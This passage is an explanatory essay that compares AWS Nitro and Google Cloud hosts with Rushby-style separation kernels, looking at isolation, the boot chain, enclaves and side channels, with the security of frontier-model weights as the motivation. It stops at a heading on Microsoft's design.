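# AWS Nitro and commercial hypervisors compared with separation kernels

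## What a separation kernel is and why cloud hosts are compared with one

A separation kernel is a very small piece of system software that divides one computer into compartments and controls which information may pass between them. It has no file system or user accounts, and the rules about who may see what are kept elsewhere. Engineers have built such kernels mainly for aircraft, military equipment and medical devices, and the survey *High-Assurance Separation Kernels* (2017) counts more than 20 implementations. Cloud providers rent out virtual machines using a hypervisor, the software that lets several virtual machines share one physical computer. Cloud hosts are compared with separation kernels because in both settings one machine serves several parties, at least one of which holds a secret that must not reach the others.

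A server with one processor, some memory and one network card can run two virtual machines, or guests, each with its own operating system. The customers whose guests may share a server are its tenants. For example, guest A might hold a company's encryption keys, while guest B belongs to a stranger who can run any code in it. Isolation holds if B's code cannot read A's keys, alter them, or intercept them as they pass through the network card.

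### Rushby's separate machines

The idea of a separation kernel comes from the computer scientist John Rushby, whose *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981) begins by criticizing the secure operating systems of the day. Their designers put all the security-critical code into a kernel and had it enforce one policy over the whole machine, typically that information may flow from low classifications to high ones and never back. Even printing conflicted with this policy. A print spooler has to read files of every classification, so it runs at the highest level, and the policy then forbids it to delete a file of lower classification after printing it. Designers therefore exempted the spooler from the policy, then the backup programs, then parts of the network code. Security then depended on the kernel plus every exempted program, and nobody had a good account of what to prove about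 that combination. Rushby calls it the trusted computing base, a term that now covers all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the isolation to hold.

Rushby's solution was to imagine a system of separate machines, in which each user has a private computer with a dedicated line to a shared file server. Only the file server needs to be trustworthy, because the computers have no other connections. The whole system is then moved onto one processor, under a kernel that only has to make the shared machine indistinguishable, from inside any compartment, from the separate ones. The security policy, which determines who may read which file, stays in the file server. The kernel contains no policy and provides only the mechanism, which is the isolation between compartments and the communication lines that connect them.

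The channels between components matter as much as the isolation, as Rushby's example of a network encryption device shows. One component receives readable data from a host computer, a cryptographic unit encrypts it, and another component sends it out. The two outer components also have to exchange packet headers in readable form, so a second channel runs between them through a small censor program, which checks that the traffic looks like headers. The software on the readable side is too large to verify, but this design doesn't require verifying it. It requires that the two sides have no channels between them except those through the cryptographic unit and the censor.

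It is awkward to prove that there is no third channel between two compartments when two legitimate ones exist. Rushby therefore cuts the legitimate ones first. A channel in software is essentially a shared object, X, which one side writes and the other reads. He cuts it by replacing X with X1 on the sender's side and X2 on the receiver's side. If the two compartments are then completely isolated, the channels he cut were the only ones between them.

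Complete isolation has an exact form. Write A(s) for everything guest A can observe when the machine is in state s, and B(s) for everything guest B can observe. Suppose the machine carries out an operation on A's behalf and moves from state s to state s′. Then two equations must hold:

A(s′) = f(A(s))

B(s′) = B(s)

Here f is the effect the operation would have had on a machine of A's own. So A gets exactly what a private machine would have given it, and B observes no change. Four more conditions extend the idea to devices and the order of execution. Any change that A's devices make to A's view must depend only on their activity and A's earlier view, and other devices may not change A's view at all. The output of A's devices and the next operation A executes must also depend only on A's view. Computer scientists now call the general property noninterference, which means that an observer's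 view of the system does not depend on data the observer is not allowed to see.

These conditions concern states and outputs. They omit elapsed time and the contents of processor caches unless the person writing the model includes them. That omission may be tolerable on an isolated minicomputer, but it is much more serious on a processor that strangers share.

Rushby also described a working kernel, the Secure User Environment, which the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment at Malvern in England had built for a PDP-11/34 minicomputer. It took up only about 5,000 words of memory, including data, because it left out almost everything. The number of compartments and the memory of each were fixed, and each device belonged permanently to one compartment. There was no scheduler, so a program ran until it voluntarily gave up the processor. Rushby recommended the approach for small, special-purpose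 systems. A cloud server is nearly the opposite, with tenants who share the hardware, create and destroy guests all day, and run whatever operating system they like. The comparison is largely about how much of the original simplicity can survive under those conditions.

### What such a kernel has to guarantee

Commercial vendors settled on a short list of properties for a separation kernel. Green Hills Software's *Security-Critical Overview*, which describes the company's INTEGRITY-178 kernel, gives a typical version. On the server with two guests, data isolation means that B can neither read nor write A's memory. Controlled information flow means that A and B can exchange data only over explicitly configured channels, if there are any. The kernel must also clear resources before reuse. When A shuts down, the kernel erases its memory before giving it to another tenant, and when the processor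 switches from A to B, the kernel removes A's data from the registers. Fault containment means that a crash in B leaves A running. Rushby had set denial of service aside as a matter of reliability because the Malvern machine did only one job, but a provider with paying tenants cannot set it aside.

A further set of demands applies to the enforcing code itself. Kleidermacher and Wolf, in *MILS Virtualization for Integrated Modular Avionics*, a 2008 paper by two Green Hills employees, give them under the acronym NEAT:

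- Non-bypassable: information has no route through the system except the defined ones.
- Evaluable: an outsider can examine the code thoroughly enough to establish that it is complete and correct.
- Always invoked: the code checks every operation that needs permission, every time, including the thousandth.
- Tamperproof: nobody can change the security settings or the code from outside the system's control, which also puts demands on how the vendor develops and delivers the product.

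Kleidermacher and Wolf report expert opinion that puts the size limit for the most rigorous evaluations at around 5,000 lines of code. Their company had a small kernel to sell, which limits how much weight the figure deserves, but some limit is reasonable because examiners can only check so much code line by line. The US government set out its own version of these expectations in the Information Assurance Directorate's *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* (SKPP, 2007), which evaluators could then use to examine products.

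### The parts of a cloud host

Rushby noticed that a separation kernel closely resembles the virtual machine monitors of the time, such as IBM's VM/370, which were hypervisors by another name. Unlike them, he noted, a separation kernel need not give each compartment an exact copy of the hardware, but it must provide communication channels between some of the compartments. These differences are fairly small. The larger one is how much code a hypervisor brings with it, and the two-guest server shows where that code comes from.

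Memory is the simplest part. Each guest's operating system keeps tables that translate the addresses its programs use into what it treats as physical addresses. The processor then translates these into real memory locations using a second set of tables, the stage-two translation tables, which the guest cannot access. If no entry in B's stage-two tables leads to A's memory, no ordinary load or store instruction in B can reach A's keys. Isolation therefore depends mostly on control of these tables, and a single wrong entry is enough to break it.

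The network card can bypass the processor's memory tables because it uses direct memory access (DMA), which lets it read and write memory without involving the processor. If B could give the card an address inside A's memory, the card would copy A's keys into an outgoing packet. The Malvern kernel banned DMA to prevent this. A modern server would be too slow to be useful without DMA, so the hardware includes an input–output memory management unit (IOMMU), which restricts each device to permitted memory much as the stage-two tables restrict each guest. Intel's version is called VT-d. The IOMMU and the code that programs it belong to the trusted computing base.

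A and B also have to share the card, so some software must run the card's driver and sort A's packets from B's. In Xen, a widely used hypervisor, a privileged guest called Dom0 does this work. The general name for such a guest is the control domain. Using a guest is convenient because an ordinary operating system already has all the drivers, but it also means that A's keys depend on that entire operating system. If B can send a malformed packet that exploits a flaw in the driver, B's owner may take over the control domain and through it reach A. Kleidermacher and Wolf make this objection to Xen. They also describe a 2008 case in which Joanna Rutkowska's team presented three ways to attack Xen, one of which used a buffer overflow in Flask, an optional layer meant to make Xen more secure. Large cloud providers have since moved much of the control domain's work onto separate hardware, which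 takes it off the processor that the guests share but does not remove the need to trust it.

A guest can make a hypercall to request an operation it cannot perform itself, such as starting another virtual processor. The hypercall transfers control to more privileged code and passes it the request and some arguments. Because every hypercall crosses the boundary between the guest and the layer beneath it, that code has to check what it receives. Requests from a hypervisor to a still more privileged component below it are also called hypercalls.

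That last arrangement led Amazon Web Services (AWS) to use Rushby's term in describing its own servers. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* credits Rushby with coining the term "separation kernel" in 1981 and applies it to the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small component that AWS has placed beneath the hypervisor on its newest servers. The hypervisor still decides which guests to create, what resources they get and when they run, but it can no longer access their state directly. It must send requests to the Isolation Engine, which checks each one. AWS describes this as a split between policy and mechanism. Its "policy" is mostly resource management, whereas Rushby's was about who may read what, but both designs are meant to keep the part that must be correct small enough to prove correct.

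### Why frontier weights raise the question

Most tenants do not need protection from a foreign intelligence service, but the companies that train the most capable AI models arguably do. An attacker could steal a model's weights, the learned parameters needed to run a copy of it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights would avoid those costs and pay only for the computers to run the model, but would also have to work out its architecture, which the weights may reveal. RAND puts the size of the weights in the terabytes, which gives defenders some chance of noticing a copy being transferred out, although copying the files leaves the originals in place.

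RAND uses five security levels to grade systems by the attacker they can likely stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions unchanged but relabels the levels WSL1 to WSL5 to distinguish them from a parallel scale.

| Level | Attacks the system should withstand | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
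| SL2 | Professional, opportunistic efforts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
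| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, with state resources |

RAND defines SL5, the highest level, more tentatively than the lower ones, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations. In 2024 it judged that level not yet achievable. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

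For a cloud host, the important difference between the lower and upper levels is how many zero-days, software flaws the vendor does not yet know about, the attacker holds. RAND assumes that the most capable states hold many at once. It cites OpenSSL, the encryption library behind much of the internet's traffic, in which researchers reported 21 high-severity flaws over nine years despite all the attention it gets. Prompt patching does little against such an attacker, which strengthens the case for a very small trusted computing base. Another possible response appears in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from an industry task force that wants SL5 within reach by 2028 or 2029. The draft calls for AI accelerator chips that would protect the weights even after an attacker has taken over the host.

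### Six kinds of evidence

No single source of evidence can settle the factual question of whether a cloud host keeps its guests apart as well as a separation kernel would. Design documents describe what the provider set out to build and which parts everyone has to trust, but they cannot establish that the provider built it that way. Certification goes further by showing whether an independent evaluator examined the product against published requirements, and how deeply, though both the requirements and the depth vary greatly. Outside reviews, in which a provider opens its designs to a security firm or other experts, can show whether informed people without a stake in the design find the provider's claims consistent with what they saw.

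Machine-checked proof is the strongest evidence on a narrower question, whether the code meets its specification in every case the model covers. It doesn't address anything the model leaves out, such as cache timing. Attack experiments are useful for those gaps because they run on real hardware, including the behaviour the model omits. They test whether a skilled team can get data across the boundary. A success is much stronger evidence than a failure, which may only mean that the team ran out of time. Vulnerability records show how often the boundary has broken in products people use, and in which component. They are bound to undercount, since a state that has found a hypervisor flaw has every reason to keep it secret.

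## AWS's design documents: how Nitro divides a server

AWS rents out virtual machines through its Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2), whose servers use a combination of hardware and software called the Nitro System. The whitepaper *The Security Design of the AWS Nitro System* (AWS, 2024) is the fullest public account of the design. AWS wrote it to help customers decide whether to trust EC2 with sensitive work, and it covers every type of virtual machine EC2 has introduced since the start of 2018.

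### From Xen to the C5

Early EC2 servers ran Xen. A guest executed nearly all its instructions directly on the processor. Xen intervened only when the guest attempted a privileged instruction, such as writing to a control register. It then emulated a permitted result and returned control to the guest. In its *Traditional virtualization primer*, AWS calls this core function relatively simple. Most of the complexity came from devices. Programs called device models imitate the network card and disk that each guest needs, and pass the guest's requests to the real hardware. Device models need drivers and an operating system, so EC2 ran them on Amazon Linux in Xen's control domain, Dom0.

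That arrangement used up a lot of each server. The hypervisor and its management software took as much as 30% of the resources, according to All Things Distributed's *Reinventing virtualization with the AWS Nitro System*, so AWS had a commercial reason to move the work elsewhere as well as a security one. It started designing a replacement in 2012 and moved one function at a time onto separate cards. McLellan (2019), in *HOT CHIPS*, relays details of the stages from a conference talk by the AWS engineer Anthony Liguori:

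- In 2013, C3 servers moved networking onto a card, which raised capacity from 100,000 to 1 million packets per second.
- C4 servers, which followed a year or so later, did the same for storage that guests reach over the network. AWS had been reserving about 20% of the processor cores for device models and could now reserve 10%.
- In February 2017, I3 servers added local drives and encrypted remote storage at the full speed of the connection.
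- In November 2017, C5 servers moved the remaining management software.

By then Dom0 had no remaining functions, and AWS removed it. According to *The Nitro System journey*, AWS also replaced Xen with a reduced hypervisor based on KVM, the virtualization code in the Linux kernel.

Before this change, guest B could use a malformed packet to attack Dom0 and, through it, guest A's encryption keys. On a C5 server, that packet goes instead to a card with a separate processor. A flaw in the card's firmware would still give B's owner control of a device that handles A's traffic, so the gain depends on how well AWS wrote that firmware and on what else the card can reach.

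### The Nitro Cards and the Controller

A Nitro server consists of a main board, whose Intel, AMD or Graviton processors run the guests, and one or more Nitro Cards. Each card is a small computer with an AWS-designed chip and its own firmware. The cards plug into the main board through PCIe, the standard internal connection for peripherals, and usually share its enclosure and power supply. *The components of the Nitro System* otherwise treats the main board and the cards as separate machines. If a server has several cards, they communicate over a small private network that doesn't depend on the main board.

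Some cards specialize in customer networking, network storage or local drives. Single-root input/output virtualization lets one card appear as many virtual devices, which the hypervisor assigns to individual guests. Data then moves directly between a guest and its virtual device. A's and B's packets leave through different virtual devices, so no software on the main processor has to sort them. This relies on the IOMMU to stop B's virtual device from reading A's memory. It also relies on the card, which still handles both tenants' traffic.

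The cards also do the encryption. AWS says the keys for storage and networking exist in readable form only in the cards' volatile memory, where neither its own staff nor any code on the main processor can reach them. If B's owner broke into the hypervisor, they would not find the storage keys there, but they could still read A's data in A's memory.

One card, the Nitro Controller, manages all the others and is the only gateway between the server and EC2's control plane, the group of services that create, change and delete customers' resources. Those services send commands to the Controller over encrypted connections. For each command, the Controller checks who sent it and whether the sender may request that operation, and it logs the result. For example, a service that collects performance figures should not have permission to start a guest.

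The Controller reads messages from a network, so a flaw in the code that interprets them would be especially dangerous. AWS says it has proved this code free of memory safety errors for any configuration file and any network input. Such a proof rules out a common kind of attack, in which a malformed message makes a program read or write outside its buffers. The code could still read a command safely and then act on it incorrectly.

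### The boot chain and the Security Chip

A server with a sound design is no use if someone has replaced its firmware, so the Controller checks everything before the main processors start. The process goes as follows:

1. The Controller starts from code in read-only memory, which measures and verifies the next layer of firmware before running it.
2. A trusted platform module, a chip that protects keys, keeps the keys to the next stage locked unless the measurements match. If something has changed, the data stays encrypted and AWS takes the server out of service before it hosts any customer.
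3. The Controller then verifies the firmware of the main board. Meanwhile the Nitro Security Chip, which sits on that board and controls its physical reset pins, stops the main processors from running at all.
4. When the checks succeed, the Controller tells the Security Chip to release the processors.
5. The Controller presents a read-only drive to the main board, and the board loads the hypervisor from it.

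AWS cannot patch the read-only code that starts the boot process after making the chip, so it applied formal methods to the boot code. Wilson (2026), an AWS vice president, says AWS proved correctness properties of early boot firmware.

After startup, the Security Chip also intercepts attempts to write to the board's firmware storage and blocks any that the Controller has not approved. Most cloud hosts leave this to the hypervisor, but AWS rents out some "bare metal" servers, on which the customer's software runs with no hypervisor. Without the chip, a tenant could rewrite the firmware on such a server to capture the next tenant's data. On servers with a hypervisor, the chip is a second barrier behind it.

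The main processor in a Nitro server does nearly all of the customers' computing, but it is subordinate to a card, the Nitro Controller, rather than in control of it as in most computers. An attacker who took over the Controller could choose which hypervisor the server runs.

### The Nitro Hypervisor

The hypervisor has few tasks. It starts and stops guests on the Controller's command, divides cores and memory among them, assigns them virtual devices and accelerators such as graphics processors (GPUs), and recovers from hardware errors. According to McLellan, Liguori said in 2019 that AWS gave each GPU to a single guest because nobody had designed GPUs for several tenants.

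AWS gives equal emphasis to what it left out of the hypervisor. The hypervisor has no networking stack, general-purpose file system, peripheral drivers or shell, and nobody can log in to it. An attacker on the internet therefore cannot send it a packet, and it has no disk driver with flaws to exploit. AWS also argues that an intruder who did get into the hypervisor would find none of the tools or network access that attackers use to spread through a company's systems. This argument is reasonable for the rest of AWS, but the omissions would do little to protect guest A, because an intruder who controls the hypervisor already controls the stage-two translation tables and can read A's keys without a shell.

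It is unclear how minimal the hypervisor is. AWS calls it small but gives no size to compare with the 5,000 words of Rushby's example kernel. In 2026 Amazon Science wrote that the Nitro Hypervisor also handles business logic, device drivers and AWS-specific features, and that it had not been designed for verification. The mention of device drivers seems to conflict with the whitepaper, though the whitepaper may mean drivers for physical peripherals and Amazon Science something broader. Either way, Amazon Science describes a more complicated program. Its description also casts doubt on the claim in All Things Distributed that formal verification "proves the Nitro System has no bugs". On Graviton5 servers, the Nitro Isolation Engine has since taken over control of access to customer data, as Saidi explains in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*.

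### Attaching a volume, step by step

In *Putting the pieces together*, AWS describes how the parts divide the work when a customer attaches an encrypted storage volume to a running guest. Suppose the guest is A.

1. The customer sends an AttachVolume command. AWS checks the customer's identity and permissions and divides the job among several control-plane services, each of which may call only some of the Controller's functions.
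2. The EC2 control plane reserves a virtual disk on the server's storage card. The storage control plane supplies the network details of the machines that hold the volume, along with an encrypted copy of the volume's data key.
3. Only AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) can decrypt that copy. The storage control plane sends it to KMS together with a public key that identifies A's particular server. KMS confirms that the customer has authorized the decryption, recovers the data key and encrypts it again under the server's public key.
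4. KMS sends the result to the Controller over an encrypted connection. A Nitro Card on the server decrypts it with the matching private key and keeps the data key in volatile memory while the volume stays attached.
5. The Controller tells the hypervisor, over PCIe, to assign the virtual disk to A.
6. The hypervisor makes the assignment and signals A's operating system as if someone had just plugged in a drive.
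7. A reads and writes the drive normally. The card encrypts each block before sending it to the storage machines and decrypts it on the way back.

The hypervisor is involved only in steps 5 and 6. It never holds the data key, and blocks move between A's memory and the card without passing through the hypervisor. Under the old design, all of this would have gone through Dom0.

Two weak points remain. First, if a wrong command or a hypervisor error assigned the virtual disk to B, the encryption would not protect A, because the card decrypts for whichever guest has the device. Second, the storage control plane chooses the public key that KMS uses in step 3, and AWS's walkthrough mentions no separate check that this key belongs to the server running A. If there is no such check, a compromised control plane could substitute another key when the customer authorizes an attachment.

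### Passive communication and operator access

The commands in this example all travel inwards, from the control plane to the Controller and then to the hypervisor. AWS sets this out as a general rule in *Passive communications design*. The hypervisor never initiates communication with the Controller, nor does the Controller initiate it with the control plane. Even performance figures and logs, which a server would normally send out, stay on the Controller until the control plane requests them.

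The rule makes break-ins easier to notice. On an ordinary server, outbound connections are so common that a malicious one can go unnoticed. Under this rule, any attempt by the hypervisor or the Controller to start one indicates a bug or an intruder. AWS says its systems block such attempts and alert staff.

The rule covers management traffic, though, and guests have their own network connections. An attacker who had escaped from B into the hypervisor could copy A's keys into B's memory and have B send them out through its ordinary virtual network device, without the hypervisor contacting anyone. Passive communication therefore protects the rest of EC2 better than it protects another guest on the same machine.

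AWS staff face a related restriction. According to AWS, the Nitro System has no mechanism by which any person or system can log in to a host, read a guest's memory or read customer data on encrypted storage. Staff who maintain a server can use only a limited set of logged administrative commands, none of which returns customer data. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) adds that AWS writes the restriction into its terms of service. This gives customers a legal claim if AWS breaks the promise, but does not technically prevent AWS from breaking it.

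Because of this restriction, engineers sometimes cannot diagnose a subtle fault on the server where it occurred and have to work with the customer to reproduce it on separate debugging hardware. AWS would have less reason to accept this inconvenience if it had kept a back door, which makes its claim somewhat more credible.

The promise covers only AWS's operators. A customer's own administrators can still log in to the customer's guests unless the customer blocks them, for example with the restricted machine images that AWS describes in *Isolate data from your own operators*.

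### Cores, memory and caches

Even if B can't read A's data directly, it might infer it through a side channel, an indirect signal such as the time an operation takes. AWS, in *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, gives the example of a program that checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake. The program takes slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly, so an attacker can work out the password character by character. Processors create similar signals when two programs share a cache, the small, fast memory that holds recently used data.

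AWS's main defence is to share less between guests. A guest of AWS's c5.4xlarge size, for example, has 32 GiB of memory and 16 virtual processors, which are the two hardware threads on each of eight physical cores. When the guest starts, the Controller directs the hypervisor to reserve those eight cores and the full 32 GiB for as long as the guest runs on that host, so no other guest's code runs on those cores. The hypervisor also avoids the common memory-saving technique of keeping one copy of a memory page when two guests hold identical ones.

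This resembles the fixed partitions of Rushby's example kernel and has the same advantage, which is that the hypervisor makes one allocation at the start and few later decisions where errors could occur. Each core normally has its own level 1 and level 2 caches, so reserving a core also reserves those caches. The exception is an older family, A1, in which several guests share the level 2 cache.

The last-level cache is different because many cores share it. On a typical Intel server with two processors, a guest half the size of the largest one fills a whole processor and has that processor's last-level cache to itself. Smaller guests may share the cache with other customers' guests. EC2 shows each guest the true layout of the hardware, so customers can work out whether their guest might be sharing.

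Separation kernels have the same difficulty on modern chips. *Applying MILS to multicore avionics systems* (Parkinson, 2016) describes how Wind River adapted its separation kernel to an eight-core processor. Each core had a private level 2 cache, but all eight shared a level 3 cache and two memory controllers. A program on one core could slow down memory access for a program on another, and could send it a hidden message by slowing it in a pattern. On a single core, the kernel's schedule can limit such signals because only one program runs at a time. With several programs running at once, the hidden channel could carry much more data.

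Parkinson's remedies were to switch off the shared cache, which reduces the channel, and to synchronize the schedules so that all eight cores process data of the same classification at any moment. With synchronized schedules the channel still exists, but it only connects cores that are handling data of the same classification. A cloud provider cannot easily arrange its tenants this way. AWS's nearest equivalent is a Dedicated Host or Dedicated Instance, which keeps other customers' guests off the physical server. This removes B from the machine, which is a stronger measure than anything the hypervisor can do.

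Burstable guests, such as those in the T3 and T4g families, are the other extreme. They are cheaper because AWS promises them more processor time and memory in total than the server has, assuming that few will need it at once. Two of them can take turns on a core, though never at the same time, and the hypervisor clears the previous guest's state from the core at every switch. It may also move memory pages out to storage and reuse the space, but it never lets two guests share a page. Unlike a c5.4xlarge, whose isolation depends largely on one correct allocation, a burstable guest relies on the hypervisor to clear everything that matters at every switch.

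AWS also keeps guests' memory out of the hypervisor's address space, the range of memory that the hypervisor's code can refer to. Some processor flaws let an attacker make privileged code briefly load data it should not use, and then recover traces of that data from a cache. An attacker can recover less this way if the hypervisor has no address for a guest's memory. AWS says this gave Nitro "natural immunity" to L1 Terminal Fault, a flaw of this general kind in Intel processors.

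### How an enclave is made

A customer may want to protect a secret from other software in the same guest. Guest A, for instance, might hold encryption keys alongside a large web application that its owner does not fully trust. AWS offers Nitro Enclaves for this purpose. An enclave is a second virtual machine that the hypervisor creates with resources taken from the first, which is called its parent.

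An administrator in the parent first sets aside some processor cores. The Linux kernel documentation's *Nitro Enclaves* requires the parent to keep processor 0 and the threads that share its core, so an enclave can never take all the cores. A program in the parent then requests an enclave through a driver, which passes the request to the hypervisor through an emulated PCI device. According to QEMU's *AWS Nitro Enclaves*, the hypervisor then creates a new virtual machine, takes the memory and whole cores that the parent donates, and starts the machine, in that order. The memory must total at least 64 MiB, come in physically contiguous blocks of 2 MiB or 1 GiB, and belong to the same region of the machine as the cores.

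From then on, the parent cannot use those cores or read that memory. The enclave runs its own operating system and has no persistent storage. Its only connection is a local socket to the parent, over which it sends a single byte to signal that it has booted. The hypervisor can also sign a measurement of the enclave's software, which a service such as KMS can check before releasing a key.

The enclave is the part of Nitro most like Rushby's network encryption device, because a single defined channel connects the small component that holds the secret to the large untrusted one. The enclave's code still has to handle whatever the parent instance sends it.

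An enclave gives no protection against the hypervisor beneath it, which separates the enclave's cores and memory in the same way as any other guest's. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), a guide by the outside security firm Trail of Bits, tells developers to assume that the hypervisor behaves correctly and without malice. It also advises treating a breach of any component in an enclave as a breach of the whole enclave. An enclave therefore helps against a careless administrator or a compromised web application, but not against someone who controls the host.

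### What customers still have to trust

Customers still depend on much of the code that AWS moved off the main processor. The firmware on the cards holds the encryption keys and handles storage data before encrypting it. The control plane decides which disk goes to which guest. Both belong to the trusted computing base, and neither is a kernel small enough for examiners to read line by line.

The update service belongs there too. AWS can replace the firmware on the cards and the entire running hypervisor while guests keep running, with almost no visible effect on them. When someone discovers a flaw, AWS can therefore repair its servers without waiting for customers to restart anything. But whoever controls updates can also change the code that enforces isolation, so the protection gained by banning operator logins depends on how well updates are controlled.

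AWS describes those controls in *Change management for the Nitro System*. At least one other team member or stakeholder and an experienced engineer from a special review programme review every change. Significant changes also get a security review. Changes then go through automated tests, which AWS says staff cannot bypass. Only the automated pipeline can use the private key that signs new software, and it logs each use. AWS then releases the new version across data centres in stages and automatically restores the old one if something behaves oddly. These measures would make it hard for one dishonest employee to insert a back door. They are less reassuring against a state that has compromised the pipeline or recruited several people, and staged release will not catch malicious code that behaves normally until its owner activates it.

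Physical access also matters because the Nitro cards and the main board share a case. According to its *Nitro System security in context*, AWS relies on guards, cameras, two-factor checks and the controlled destruction of old drives for physical security.

Rushby's design also had trusted parts outside the kernel, such as the file server and the censor. In one respect Nitro is closer to his original picture than a separation kernel is, because its cards are physically separate machines joined by defined connections. But he expected designers to keep each trusted part simple enough to verify on its own. AWS reports proofs for the boot code and the Controller's message parser. These are sensible places to begin, but they cover a small part of what the customer trusts.

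The design documents can't establish how well the rest works. Even if memory is pinned as they describe, the code that fills the stage-two tables could contain a mistake, and the features AWS kept could have flaws. Customers can't check the documents against the hypervisor's source code because AWS keeps it private. AWS did let the security firm NCC Group review the architecture in 2023.

### Nitro against the separation-kernel properties

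The table below compares the original Nitro Hypervisor, without the Isolation Engine, against the four functions that vendors expect of a separation kernel, then against the four NEAT requirements for the enforcing code. Nitro has a plausible mechanism for nearly every property, and the weakest match is evaluability.

| Separation-kernel property | Nitro feature meant to supply it | What remains open |
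|---|---|---|
| Data isolation | Reserved memory for each guest; stage-two tables under the hypervisor's control | One wrong table entry exposes another guest's memory |
| Controlled information flow | Separate virtual devices for each guest; a single local socket for each enclave | Smaller guests may share a last-level cache, which can carry signals |
| Clearing of resources before reuse | Cores reserved for the life of a fixed-performance guest; clearing of core state between burstable guests | The hypervisor has to clear every relevant part of the processor each time |
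| Fault containment | Dedicated cores and memory; device handling on separate cards | All guests on a server depend on the same hypervisor and cards |
| Non-bypassable | The Controller as sole gateway to the control plane; no operator login | Software updates can change the enforcing code |
| Evaluable | A reduced hypervisor without a networking stack, shell or general file system | AWS gives no size, keeps the code private and did not design it for verification |
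| Always invoked | Processor checks on every guest memory access; Controller checks on every management command | The checks enforce whatever the hypervisor and control plane have configured, including mistakes |
| Tamperproof | Verified boot; Security Chip control of firmware writes; signed updates | Customers have to trust AWS's signing pipeline and physical security |

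## Design documents from Google, Microsoft and others

Google and Microsoft have also moved networking and storage work off the processors that run guests, but they left more software on them than AWS did. AWS reduced its host software to a hypervisor with no shell or networking stack. Google's servers still run Linux beside the guests, and Microsoft's run a cut-down Windows. AMD, Intel and Arm offer a different kind of protection, in which the processor keeps a guest's data secret from the hypervisor, whatever the hypervisor's size.

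### Google Cloud's hardened KVM

Compute Engine, Google's service for renting virtual machines, uses KVM, which runs the guests' instructions and manages their stage-two tables from inside the Linux kernel. KVM is usually paired with QEMU, an open-source program that emulates the guests' devices, but Google wrote its own emulator. Honig and Porter (2017) explain why in *7 ways we harden our KVM hypervisor at Google Cloud*. QEMU can emulate many kinds of computer on many kinds of host, and each combination adds code that might contain a flaw. Google needed to support only one processor architecture and a few devices, so its emulator could be simpler and easier to test. Google has since lost part of that advantage because it now rents out Arm machines too.

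Google also removed parts of KVM that it didn't need, such as an old mouse driver, and limited the instructions that KVM would emulate. In 2017 it was moving more of the emulation out of the kernel. Wilhelm (2021), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, explains that this limits the damage a flaw can do. A provider can confine the device program in a sandbox, so a flaw there gives guest B's owner control of one restricted program. It can't sandbox KVM in the same way because KVM is part of the host kernel. A flaw that lets B run code in KVM exposes guest A and everything else on the server, however well Google wrote the device program.

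Honig and Porter report that Google's staff had found nine vulnerabilities in KVM. About half of their discoveries came from reading code and half from fuzzing (feeding a program large numbers of malformed inputs). In the same period, outsiders found none that affected Google Cloud. Google was evidently searching hard, but its record is weak evidence about flaws that neither group found. Honig and Porter also considered side-channel attacks very impractical on a service as large as Compute Engine. L1TF Reloaded, a later experiment on Google Cloud, contradicted that judgement.

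### Titan, Titanium and Google's own staff

Google's Titan chip does the job that AWS divides between the Nitro Controller and the Security Chip. It sits between the main processor and the flash memory that holds the processor's boot firmware. According to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip*, when the server powers on, Titan holds the processor in reset while Titan tests its own memory and verifies its own firmware. It then checks the signature on the processor's firmware and releases the processor only if the check succeeds. Titan also protects against someone reinstalling old firmware that Google signed but that has a known flaw. Google can revoke such versions across all its servers, and Titan then rejects them.

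Titan is one part of Titanium, Google's wider set of custom hardware. Google Cloud's *Titanium* lists 11 families of virtual machine that use it, including C3, C4 and X4. A separate adapter card handles their networking and storage, and additional offload processors encrypt data on its way to the network or a drive. According to Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*, these processors also sanitize guests' storage commands before passing them to drives from other manufacturers. Without that step, B could send a malformed command straight to a drive that also holds A's data.

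The Linux kernel, KVM and the device programs remain on the main processor. Titanium reduces their workload, which leaves fewer places where a flaw could occur, but a flaw in KVM still exposes every guest.

Google's rules on who can log in are more complicated than AWS's. Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services* covers production machines in general. Most staff have no shell access and must send commands through a proxy, where a second person approves each one. A few teams that work on low-level infrastructure keep direct shell access, also with a second approver. One person may log in alone only in an emergency in which Google has locked itself out. That person uses keys that Google keeps offline on tamper-resistant hardware, and Google records the whole session. Google Cloud says operators cannot log in at all to the servers that run customers' guests. It is unclear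 whether the emergency keys work on those servers.

Google Cloud requires its most sensitive services to run on dedicated machines, so that a less trusted program cannot reach them through a kernel flaw or processor side channel. This policy is only indirect evidence about Compute Engine, because Google's internal services are by default separated only by process boundaries, which are weaker than those between virtual machines. Google doesn't give customers dedicated machines by default, but a customer with an equally valuable secret can follow the same policy by paying for a sole-tenant node, a server that runs no other customers' virtual machines.

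Outsiders can read more of Google's host than of Nitro. KVM is open source, and Google contributes its changes to the project. Google also helps develop OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open designs for security hardware. But the device program and much of the offload firmware are proprietary, so an outside examiner could not assess the isolation as a whole.

### Microsoft's root partition and Azure Boost

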